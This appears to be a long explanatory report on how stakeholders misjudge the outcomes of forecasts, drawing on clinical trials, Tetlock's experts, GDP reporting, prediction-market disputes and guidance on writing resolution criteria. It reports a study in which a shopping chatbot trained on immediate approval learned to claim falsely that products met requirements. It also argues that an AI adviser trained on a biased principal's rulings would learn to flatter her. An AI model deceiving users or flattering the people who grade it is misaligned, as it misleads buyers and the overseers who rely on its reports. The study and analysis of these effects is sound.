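The bias can favour either the new treatment or the older one. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covers trials that measured the time until a particular event happened to a patient. In seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard alternative, unblinded assessors exaggerated the new treatment's benefit by an average of 27%. Four other trials compared oral and intravenous versions of the same drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection. In those trials, unblinded assessors favoured the older, intravenous version, presumably because they trusted it more.

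That reversal would fit a principal who is lenient about events she hopes for and strict about events she fears. But four trials of one disease are weak evidence, and their average was also compatible with no bias. When the researchers pooled all 11 trials, the opposing estimates partly cancelled out, leaving no clear overall effect.

It is less clear whether a larger stake produces a larger bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had two team members who hadn't seen the results score how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, as a rough guide to how much those assessors wanted the treatment to succeed. The scores showed no significant link with the exaggeration, though a real link could easily go unnoticed in 21 trials. The review is much better evidence about assessors who know what the result is supposed to be than about assessors who stand to gain from it.

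How much room an outcome leaves for judgement may matter more, although the evidence for that is also weak. The average ratio was 0.55, a large exaggeration, in trials with clearly subjective outcomes, and 0.93, almost no exaggeration, in those with moderately subjective outcomes. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant either. None of the trials used a plainly objective outcome such as death, so they can't show how a principal would rule on something like the date on a signed contract.

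### Larger studies that found no bias

A larger study, which Hróbjartsson co-wrote, found no bias on average. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling several trials of a similar treatment, for a total of 1,153 trials. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the trials that had blinded the people involved with those that had not. For subjective outcomes reported by an observer, which 46 of the meta-analyses covered, the average ratio was 1.01. The uncertainty around that figure allows for an exaggeration of up to 14%, well below 36%. More subjective outcomes didn't show a clearly larger effect.

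*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a similar result for drug side effects. Across 858 trials, estimates of harm were practically the same in trials with unblinded assessors as in those with blinded ones, for both subjective and objective outcomes.

Unlike the earlier reviews, these studies compare different trials, each with its own patients and hospitals. Teams that blind their assessors may also select patients or follow them up differently, which can hide a bias or create one. Moustgaard and colleagues also counted trials with unclear reporting as unblinded in their main analysis, which would have reduced any difference if some of those trials had used blinded assessors. They say their result could mean that blinding matters less than people believe or could reflect the limits of their method, and they recommend that trials keep using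 blinding.

The trials with two assessors also have weaknesses. In all 21, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found at least one other possible reason for the verdicts to differ, such as a long gap between the two assessments, or one assessor examining a wound while the other looked at a photograph. Few teams appoint two assessors, and those that do may do so because they expect problems with the assessments. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review of comparisons both within and between trials, still rates the within-trial evidence as moderately certain and the between-trial evidence as less certain. It concludes that unblinded assessors probably lead trials to overestimate benefits.

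The trials with two assessors are the closer comparison, because a company wants to know how two people would rule on the same customer. But the larger studies are a reason not to assume that every resolver who knows the forecast will misread a third of the failures. Many unblinded assessors may not care much how the trial turns out.

The chief executive does care, and she also ran the effort to keep her customers, so she is more like the doctor giving the treatment than the assessor. The study of side effects found no difference for assessors, but it did find one for those closest to the treatment. After the researchers removed trials in which nobody had the side effect, the harm ratio was 0.68 where health care providers knew who was getting the drug and 0.64 where patients knew, which suggests that these trials understated the harm. But people who know about the treatment may also behave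 differently, so misjudgement need not be the whole explanation. Moustgaard and colleagues also found no clear effect on estimates of benefit when either providers or patients knew.

### Experts explaining their own failed forecasts

The chief executive may also be judging her own prediction, since she told investors that customers were staying. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people in a similar position. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he compared political experts' forecasts with what later happened and recorded how the experts explained their failures.

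*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes the near miss as the most familiar defence of a failed prediction. Experts commonly said that the event had almost happened, so the miss shouldn't count against them. Almost none of them extended this excuse to others who had predicted the same event. Some also claimed to have made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Forecasters who had started out thinking they were good at forecasting ended up sounding deeply sceptical that anyone could do it.

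Near misses are sometimes informative. A forecast that software will ship in June is more accurate if it ships in July than if the company abandons it. But experts apply a double standard when they count only their own near misses, since anyone who believed that near misses should count would count them for everybody. Tetlock also adjusted his scores to allow for the experts' defences, but this did not close the gap between the worst-performing experts and the rest.

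The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea, did worst. Foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas, did better. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. They also changed their minds more when a result surprised them. Tetlock used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much each expert should have changed their estimate. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs about 19%. If an estimate should have fallen from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would lower it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised their estimates in the wrong direction.

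Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had, though foxes did this less. A principal with the same habit could sincerely believe in April that she had always doubted a customer would renew, and would then have little reason to question how she had made up her mind about the other customers.

Tetlock's experts could complain about a score but couldn't change it, because he kept the record. A principal who rules on her own questions can use the same defence to justify resolving one as yes. If the billing software ships three weeks late, she can decide that only the timing was off, and the forecast will then count as a success in the adviser's training data. Her position also differs from theirs because she is judging the adviser's forecast rather than her own. If she has repeated it to investors, she has the same reason to defend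 it as if she had made it herself. If she dismissed it, the experts' treatment of one another suggests that she won't give it the benefit of the doubt.

The research suggests that experience is poor protection against misjudging results, since the people studied were experts on their own subjects. The better forecasters differed in how they responded to being wrong, and a company can't easily tell from a principal's seniority whether she is one of them. The research doesn't show how often an expert with the power to rule on her own predictions would have ruled wrongly.

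### Governments reporting their own growth

Like the chief executive, a government that publishes its country's growth figures influences the result, controls much of the evidence and benefits from good news. It may also be able to put pressure on the statisticians. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared countries' own figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, with the light that satellites record at night.

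Economies tend to give off more light as they grow. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* points out that satellite images of this light are harder to manipulate than ordinary accounting data. The method compares how much growth governments report for the same increase in light. Suppose that when a country becomes 10% brighter, democracies typically report 3% growth and autocracies 4%. Either autocracies are exaggerating, or growth in their economies produces less light.

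Using satellite data from 1992 to 2013, Martinez found that the same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than elsewhere. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%. Over ten years, that government would report total growth of 22% as 31%.

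Autocracies and democracies differ in many ways that could affect their lights. For example, a country that grows by exporting oil may brighten less than one that grows by building suburbs. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez (2017) examined economic structure, the quality of statistical offices, urbanisation and access to electricity, and reported that these differences couldn't explain the gap.

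His better evidence is that the gap was wider in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. A government has more to gain from a high figure when growth is low or an election is near, and less to lose from one when looking poor no longer helps it qualify for aid. A permanent difference in how economies use light wouldn't explain why the gap changed with the incentive.

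The 35% is still an inference, because nobody has the true growth figures. It uses the democracies' figures as its baseline, so if they also exaggerate, the autocracies' true overstatement would be larger. Something else could also change whenever the incentive to exaggerate does. For example, a government that raised public salaries before an election might add to GDP without adding much light. Because the estimate is an average, it can't establish that any particular country has exaggerated. Satellite data also can't show whether a minister ordered a false figure or an official made optimistic assumptions in good faith.

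The damage to an adviser would depend on where the resolution criteria put the threshold. Suppose the question is whether an economy will grow by at least 2.5%, and the government overstates growth by 35%. If true growth were anywhere from about 1.9% to just under 2.5%, the question would wrongly resolve as yes, but if it were 1%, the question would still correctly resolve as no. Exaggeration therefore does the most harm when many results fall just short of the target, which could easily happen in a company whose managers set targets they expect to be barely achievable.

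The study also shows the value of evidence that the interested party doesn't write. Governments could revise their accounts, but not the satellite's record. The company's accounts provide the same kind of evidence about the chief executive's renewals.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

People with a stake do misjudge results, but their judgement after seeing the results may still be better than their immediate approval. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. In a related test with chatbots that advise shoppers, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings that users give straight after the conversation with ratings they give after seeing how the purchase turned out.

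In the main task, a shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. The researchers scored each decision by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

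For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons between pairs of conversations, using a larger language model as both the shopper and the judge. When they trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on the judge's immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When the judge saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

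The researchers then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after the researchers told the buyers whether their product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
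| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so a developer who looked only at them would have had little warning that the advice was bad.

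The training also carried over somewhat to tasks other than shopping. On tests for made-up information, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on delayed feedback and slipped to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. On a measure of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), where lower is better, the score fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with delayed feedback and rose to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

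Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to judging the chatbot's answer on evidence that the answer can't affect. For example, persuading a shopper that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change the television's actual resolution. They argue that this works even if the outcomes come from the chatbot's own simulation and contain mistakes, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. The chatbot then gains nothing by distorting the shopper's expectations.

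If the person being advised lets the forecast or the adviser's own summary of events affect her ruling on whether a prediction came true, that ruling is no longer independent of the adviser. If she is simply lenient, whatever the adviser says, her ruling stays independent, but the adviser still learns to match her bias.

Even so, training an adviser on lenient rulings can preserve information that training it for immediate approval destroys. With the chief executive's leniency from the earlier example, customers with a 20%, 40% or 80% chance of renewing get forecasts of 48%, 60% and 85%. The forecasts are too high, but the customers are still in the right order, so she could use the list to decide whom to call first. An adviser trained only to please her might give all three 90%. The order can also be lost if she tends to rule in favour of whatever was forecast, because this can push every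 forecast towards 100%.

Judging the chatbot fairly after the outcome was much easier in the shopping experiment than it would be in a company. The participants chose from a few set questions and read replies written in advance. They had no investors to reassure, and the researchers told them whether the television met the requirement, so they never had to decide what counted as a failure. They marked the chatbot down after a plain failure, but this doesn't show that they would have recorded the failure themselves if it had embarrassed them.

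The simulated judge had no stake either, so the experiment can't show what a model would learn from the rulings of a user who has one. A direct test would train two copies of one adviser on the same questions, using the user's rulings for one and an independent judge's for the other. If the first copy gave higher probabilities than the second to events the user wanted, and those events happened no more often than the second copy predicted, the first copy would have learned from her rulings to flatter her.

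## What prediction markets show about resolvers with a stake

The simulated judge in the shopping experiment gained nothing from its verdicts. On some prediction markets, the people who rule on an outcome can also hold bets on it, and enough of their activity is public for outsiders to study.

A prediction market sells shares in the possible answers to a question. If the resolver rules yes, each Yes share pays $1 and each No share pays nothing, and a no ruling does the reverse. Suppose the question is whether the chief executive's billing software will ship on time, and Yes shares cost 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 20 cents on each share, so he buys, and the price rises. Traders therefore tend to push the price towards their combined estimate of the probability. But the market can't pay out until the resolver rules, and it pays according to the ruling even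 if the ruling is wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* explains how a trader could exploit this. Once the true answer is clear, shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing. Someone who bought 100,000 of them at 2 cents each would pay $2,000 and collect $100,000 if he could get the ruling to go his way.

### Manifold's creators

On Manifold, people bet with a play currency called mana. Any user can create a question, bet on it and later resolve it by their own judgement. This is the closest prediction markets come to a chief executive grading her adviser, because the same person chooses and words the question, hopes for a particular answer and decides how it resolves.

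Manifold has reasons for giving creators so much power. Its guidance for moderators aims to preserve creators' autonomy, since many users are proud of their markets and feel that they own them. It also aims for quick rulings, and a creator is often the person following the question most closely. Manifold has even encouraged creators to bet on their own questions. The usual argument is that a creator's bets add what he knows to the price.

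Defenders of the system also say that traders can protect themselves, because nobody has to bet on a question and a trader who dislikes how someone rules can avoid that person's markets in future. Creators can lose income if this happens, because Manifold pays them 5 mana for each of the first 50 traders a question attracts and 1 mana for each trader after that, up to a cap. A creator whose question draws 50 people earns 250 mana even if they win no bets.

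Some users still objected to creators betting on questions they would resolve. In an online discussion of a market about a possible lawsuit, one user said this would almost certainly be illegal in a market with real money and that, in his experience, creators who did it predictably ruled unfairly. The market's creator replied that he had bet on yes, and that every change he had made to the resolution criteria had made a yes less likely. This is decent evidence that he acted in good faith, but he could as easily have changed the criteria in his own favor. The critic's claim about creators in general was an impression, not based on a count of rulings.

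Traders could already rate how a creator had resolved a question, and Manifold's staff said they had been considering letting creators hand the decision to someone else. Staff and moderators could also overturn a ruling, though they said they did so only in extreme cases, which their written rules defined.

| What the creator has done | What moderators may do |
|---|---|
| Ruled in a way that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria | Correct the ruling and warn the creator |
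| Ruled in a way that is defensible, even if only just | Comment, but leave the ruling alone |
| Gained a lot from an ambiguous ruling for the first time | Give the benefit of the doubt and a warning, unless the fraud is very obvious |
| Done so again, or committed fraud | Correct the ruling if there is a right answer, void it if there isn't, and report the creator for a possible fine or ban |

Under these rules, the chief executive from the earlier examples could count a three-month extension as a renewal. Many people would disagree with her, but moderators would let the ruling stand because some would find it defensible. They would overrule her if she recorded a cancelled contract as a renewal. Such overrides do little about leniency, because most lenient rulings look defensible individually.

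Voiding also has a weakness as a remedy. A creator who is about to lose his bet on an ambiguous question can rule in his own favour. If the moderators then void the question, he gets his stake back, which leaves him better off than ruling against himself. Only the threat of a fine or a ban discourages this, and the rules generally provide for a warning on a first offence.

Manifold lets a creator both bet on a question and judge it when others can check his ruling. If only he or his friends can check it, as with a question about whether he will go on a date, the question doesn't count towards the site's competitive leagues by default. Manifold makes an exception if the creator doesn't trade on the question, gives his friends no inside advantage and says at the start what concrete evidence he will provide.

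### How holders of the UMA token settle disputes

Polymarket's users bet real money, and in its early years its own staff decided their disputes. The Wall Street Journal reports that Polymarket began sending disputes to an outside service called UMA in early 2022. At the time, Polymarket was settling allegations by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, that it had broken US rules. It had a reason besides accuracy to use UMA, because leaving rulings to a scattered group of outsiders strengthened its argument that it was an offshore platform beyond American regulation. Most other prediction-market companies, including its rival Kalshi, decide disputes themselves.

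UMA's procedure begins when someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, a deposit they can lose if the answer turns out to be wrong. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it becomes the ruling and the market pays out. A challenger must also put down a bond. If the dispute persists, it goes to a vote among people who have staked UMA's digital tokens, meaning they have locked the tokens up as a kind of security deposit. The voters argue about the evidence on Discord, a chat platform, and a vote takes two to four days.

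In UMA, the more tokens someone holds, the more their vote counts. Most voters are anonymous, and they can vote on questions they have bet on. UMA fines those who vote with the minority, and says this pushes voters towards the correct answer.

That fine has the same weakness as the pay scheme in Prendergast's model, where a boss paid an engineer for agreeing with the boss's own guess. If every voter studied the evidence alone, the truth would be the obvious answer to agree on, and the fine would reward careful work. But voters talk to one another, and some traders look for signs of how a vote will go by watching UMA.rocks, a group that lets token holders pool their votes under a committee. It cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes. A small holder who expects the large holders to choose a wrong answer can expect to be fined for voting correctly.

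UMA's system also has no check on a wrong vote, because the winning answer is correct by definition. The main deterrent is indirect, in that corrupt rulings would reduce trust in UMA and make its tokens worth less. *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, which proposes a second level of review, objects that this loss is unrelated to what a voter could gain from one market. If a bad ruling cut the tokens' total value by $1 million, someone who held 5% of them would lose $50,000, but he might have made several times that on his bet.

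Polymarket can intervene, but it seldom does. Crypto Valley Journal describes a 2024 case about whether Donald Trump's son Barron was involved in a cryptocurrency. Polymarket overrode UMA's ruling and compensated the traders who had bet yes.

Polymarket has kept UMA despite the criticism. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that the company began live trials of a rebuilt system in October 2026 and tentatively planned to use it for all new markets from 2 November. The new system can take rulings from UMA, Chainlink's automated data feeds, and other sources.

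### How often voters have a stake

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis that matched UMA's voting records with Polymarket's trading data over the previous year. The newspaper could link at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold tokens) cast more than half of the votes.

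These figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not how often a conflict changed a ruling. A dispute counts among the 300 if a single voter had a small bet on it, even if he voted against his own interest or his side lost heavily. The Journal may also have missed some conflicts, because it could count only the links it could trace, and anyone planning to vote for his own bet has good reason to use a separate account.

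James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He said the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. Polymarket added that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. But traders had already disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket bets by the time of the article, more than in all of 2025.

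UMA's votes also suggest most disputes are more ordinary than the complaints imply. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* examined 3,323 votes on questions submitted before June 2026.

| Final decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

"Too early" means that someone proposed an answer before the rules allowed one, even if that answer might have become correct later. Usually this is an impatient mistake, and the vote corrected it. The remaining 1,531 votes include the cases where a biased voter could have done harm, but the table doesn't show how many of those rulings were wrong. Premature proposals can also do harm, as the dispute over Ukraine's minerals shows.

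Many contested rulings depend on how to read the criteria. The Journal reports that Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the government of Lebanon, and traders disagreed over whether that covered Hezbollah, which is based there. Wilhelm had read the rules carefully and thought it did not. Holders of 87% of the voting tokens decided that it did, and he lost his money. He and other losing traders set up a forum called Whale Eaters to discuss manipulation by large holders. But the vote was so lopsided that it is hard to say whether a few voters with a stake imposed the result or most voters read the rules differently from him.

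One voter, who goes by the name Scout, defended having a stake. UMA.rocks had removed him from its committee over allegations of past market manipulation, which he denied. He admitted to the Journal that he routinely bet on disputed questions while voting on how to resolve them. In his view, people with nothing at stake spent five minutes at most on the evidence, whereas his bets gave him a reason to research it properly. He said UMA could have "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest", and that there was no good middle ground.

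Scout is right that careful rulings take effort and that somebody needs a reason to make that effort. But a bet rewards a voter for research only until he buys his shares. After that, he does better by finding arguments for his side than by finding out that he was wrong. Scout also assumes that a stake in the result is the only way to reward that effort. UMA could instead pay neutral voters for the time they spend on the evidence, as a company can pay an auditor.

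### Ukraine's minerals

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Traders had bought and sold about $7 million worth of shares. Somebody proposed resolving the market as yes, although no qualifying agreement existed, and another trader challenged the proposal. The voters who settle disputes should have ruled that it was too early or, once April came, resolved the market as no, but they accepted yes.

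Crypto Valley Journal reports that a single actor cast 25% of the votes. Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented governance attack. A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so others must have voted the same way. Some may have believed the answer, while others may have seen a large holder moving towards yes and followed to avoid the fine for being in the minority. The vote totals don't show how many people were in each group.

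This is the clearest of the three disputes because the ruling contradicted the public evidence. Somebody noticed the premature proposal and put up money to dispute it, as UMA intended, but the people who then had to decide were the weak point.

### Zelensky's suit

In 2025, traders on a prediction market bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He went to a NATO meeting in an outfit that several news outlets called a suit. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, UMA's token holders were reluctant to agree with the outlets, and the market resolved as no. Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* puts the size of the dispute at $237 million.

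Everyone could look at photographs of the same jacket, so better evidence would not have settled the matter. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* treats the case as one that may have no single true answer. That makes it hard to prove any voter wrong or to punish him for it. A voter who had bet on no could have voted in his own financial interest and still sincerely believed that the outfit wasn't a suit. The chief executive is in the same position when she decides whether a version without its invoicing module counts as shipped.

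### Strategy's bitcoin

The third dispute was about timing. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for its vast bitcoin holdings, and its chairman, Michael Saylor, had repeatedly said he would never sell. Polymarket ran a market on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. New York time on 31 May 2026.

Strategy sold 32 of its 843,706 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. It was the company's first reported sale since December 2022. Strategy disclosed it on 1 June in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing gave figures as of 4 p.m. on 31 May, so the sale took place before the deadline.

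Two proposals to resolve the market as "no" were both challenged, which sent the question to UMA's voters. Meanwhile, Polymarket added a clarification to the resolution criteria after people had already placed their bets. Polymarket wrote that neither the company, nor blockchain data, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's time frame, and added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Frances, of the news site Coinspeaker, reports that the clarification appeared only after the argument had begun, and that several traders accused Polymarket of moving the goalposts.

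The criteria needed to specify whether a sale had to happen by the deadline or become public by then. A company can make that choice when it writes its own criteria. Both readings are defensible. Anyone checking the evidence at midnight on 31 May would have found no sale, and waiting for late disclosures may delay resolution for a long time. But the question was whether the company would sell, and the company itself had now said that it did. Nobody seriously doubted the sale, and markets on the same question with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved as yes without a dispute.

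UMA's token holders could vote "no" if the announcement counted, "yes" if the sale counted, or "too early" if the rules were too vague to decide. The vote ended on 3 June with a "no". Polymarket had published its clarification before the vote, so we can't tell from the result whether the token holders reached this reading themselves or deferred to the platform. If they deferred, whoever wrote the clarification effectively decided the outcome. The chief executive would have the same power if she could add to her own resolution criteria in April, no matter who then applied them.

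While the vote was still pending, No shares traded at 99.8 cents and Yes shares cost less than a cent, even though Strategy had just told a regulator that it had sold bitcoin. The traders knew about the filing, but they were forecasting the vote because it decided who got paid. Even someone certain that the sale had happened had no reason to pay 5 cents for a Yes share unless he thought the voters might agree with him. An adviser whose score depends on a principal's ruling has the same incentive to predict the ruling rather than the event, although the traders could see the two diverge.

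Press estimates of total trading range from $60 million to $85 million, but they count a share every time it changes hands, so less money than that depended on the ruling. Individual losses were still large. One trader put his side's loss at about $500,000. Another had paid about $35,000 for 50,000 Yes shares, or 70 cents each, and would have received $50,000 if the ruling had been yes.

Several reports called the dispute the largest since the one about Zelensky's suit, but by the middle of June traders were in a larger one, over a $345 million market on peace with Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The two sides in the conflict had reached an interim agreement, but the contract required a permanent one.

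### The lawsuit over the bitcoin ruling

Two of the losing traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued on 3 July in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* lists the defendants as the two companies that operate Polymarket, its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and its chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber.

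The traders argue that the market's rules named information from Strategy as the main source for the ruling, and that the company's filing met those rules. Their complaint, quoted in The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), says that a market which won't honour a proven event "does not seek truth; it controls payout." The traders also say Polymarket changed the question from whether Strategy had sold bitcoin by 31 May to whether anyone had confirmed the sale by then.

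The traders accuse Polymarket of breach of contract, unjust enrichment, deceptive practices and false advertising. They want the $1 that each of their Yes shares would have paid, plus further damages and an injunction. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how its contracts resolve, so the court may have to decide how far those terms protect the company when it wrote the clarification itself. Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant reported the suit, and there was no news of a decision by early October 2026. The traders' allegations are untested, but nobody disputes the dates of the sale and the filing.

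### An adviser has no losing side

A company can't use these disputes to estimate how often its own principal will rule wrongly. Polymarket's figure of 0.2% covers every contract on the site, including those on sports results and cryptocurrency prices, which leave much less to argue about than questions about half-finished software and reorganisations. Conflicted voters may also have bets on opposite sides of a question, so that their biases partly cancel out. The chief executive tends to want the same answer each time, and when she rules alone, there are no other voters to offset her bias.

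The largest difference is that a wrong ruling in a prediction market gives someone a reason to complain. Each Yes share has a matching No share, so a wrong ruling takes from one trader exactly what it gives to another. The loser has a reason to read the criteria closely, put up a bond and collect evidence. If he still loses, he can protest in public or go to court. Outsiders know about the disputes over Ukraine's minerals and Strategy's bitcoin largely because people who lost money complained publicly. Their complaints don't prove that a ruling was wrong, since people who lose bets complain about correct rulings too, but a reviewer can use them to decide which rulings to check. A market's creator has to face the people who bet against him even on Manifold, where only play money is at stake.

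Suppose an AI adviser gives a customer a 30% chance of renewing, the customer leaves, and the chief executive records a renewal because of a friendly email. In a prediction market, anyone who lost money because of that ruling would have a reason to challenge it. The adviser gets a worse score without objecting, and training makes the reasoning behind its 30% estimate less likely next time. Developers could ask the adviser to write an objection whenever it thinks a ruling is wrong, but someone besides the chief executive would have to read the objections.

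After enough training on the chief executive's rulings, the adviser would have little to object to. It would forecast a 60% chance of renewal, and when she recorded a lost customer as a renewal, its score would be 0.16 instead of 0.36. The ruling would give her a success and the adviser a better score. It would harm others, such as a lender who relied on her record or a successor who hired too many support staff, and they may not know that she made a ruling.

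## Fixing the resolution criteria before the forecast is made

A company can take away much of the chief executive's room to choose by writing the resolution criteria before the adviser gives its forecast. At that stage she knows that she wants a yes, but she doesn't know which facts she would have to stretch to get one. The drafting goes in this order:

1. State the event in one sentence.
2. Check that someone who knew every fact about the future could answer without asking what the sentence means.
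3. Name the source of evidence, and a fallback in case it fails.
4. Set the deadline, and specify whether the event or its disclosure must meet it.
5. List the edge cases and decide each one.
6. Specify when the resolver may void the question.
7. Name the person who may clarify the criteria, and the date after which nobody may.
8. Store a dated copy that the principal can't alter.

### The event and the clairvoyance test

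A vague verb can leave a question with several answers. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, might issue a press release, get a testing permit or carry a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. A principal who had promised an expansion could count whichever came first.

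Decision analysts check for this with the *clairvoyance test*. They imagine a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future but has no expertise or judgement. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it at once, without asking what somebody meant. A clairvoyant with judgement would fill gaps in the question himself, as the chief executive does when she rules on a forecast.

In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (1978), Staël von Holstein and Matheson apply the test to "the price of wheat in 1980". The clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether the price was for buying or selling. They suggest asking instead for the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. This version still omits the kind of wheat, although the exchange's contract may have specified it. SmartOrg's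 *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) calls the test "surprisingly difficult to pass". Its example is a company's production costs, where the clairvoyant would have to ask about inflation, depreciation and shared overheads before giving a number.

Some questions are too broad to resolve clearly, however carefully someone words them. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend replacing such a question with several narrow ones. For example, a writer can replace the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with two others: whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, and whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency.

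The person who writes a question can easily miss a second way to read it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Separate agents then rated each question's quality, its clarity and whether another agent could resolve it. The researchers kept only the top-rated questions and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. Human forecasters still rejected 12 of a sample of 149 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A company can run a similar check with little effort by asking a colleague, or a model other than the adviser, to look for two readings of each draft question.

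### Evidence and deadlines

Clear wording doesn't help if the evidence never appears. Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 of their questions by hand, and he found three that the resolver should have voided because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the permitted sources didn't publish the figure at all. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions need voiding, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, although a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a rate as high as 8%. A company can prevent many of these failures by checking that the source it plans to name has last year's answer, because a source without it probably won't have next year's.

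The source may also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the market resolved, the map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket resolved the question as yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. People who care about the answer could edit a sales database in the same way. Invoices are safer evidence of a renewal because the finance department needs them for another purpose, and the criteria can give them precedence over the sales team's notes.

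The criteria also need a rule for missing evidence. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. Their automated resolvers got it wrong because they found no news of additions and treated that as proof that there were none. A lack of news is poor evidence about entries in a database, though it would be good evidence that the United States had not attacked Greenland. For renewals, the criteria could specify that the answer is no if the contract register holds no signed 12-month contract on the ruling date. The chief executive would then gain nothing by never asking for the contract.

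A deadline can apply to the event or to the news of it, and nobody had made clear enough which one applied before the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a collection of past rulings and the reasoning behind them, includes markets of both kinds. For a market on a large earthquake before August 2025, the earthquake had to happen by the end of July, but the US Geological Survey had until 7 August to list it. After that, another credible source could be used instead. In markets on presidential executive orders, an order that hasn't appeared in the Federal Register by noon the next day doesn't count, even if the president signed it in time.

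Either rule works if the forecaster knows it beforehand. A company will usually want the earthquake version, because it is asking for advice about the event. A fixed period for late evidence also gives every question a ruling date, so the chief executive can't record successes at once and leave failures open. The criteria should also include a time zone. In a market about airline evacuations before March, someone proposed a "no" resolution just after midnight in New York, when it was still February in Hawaii and the US aviation regulator could still have recorded an evacuation.

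### Edge cases, voiding and later changes

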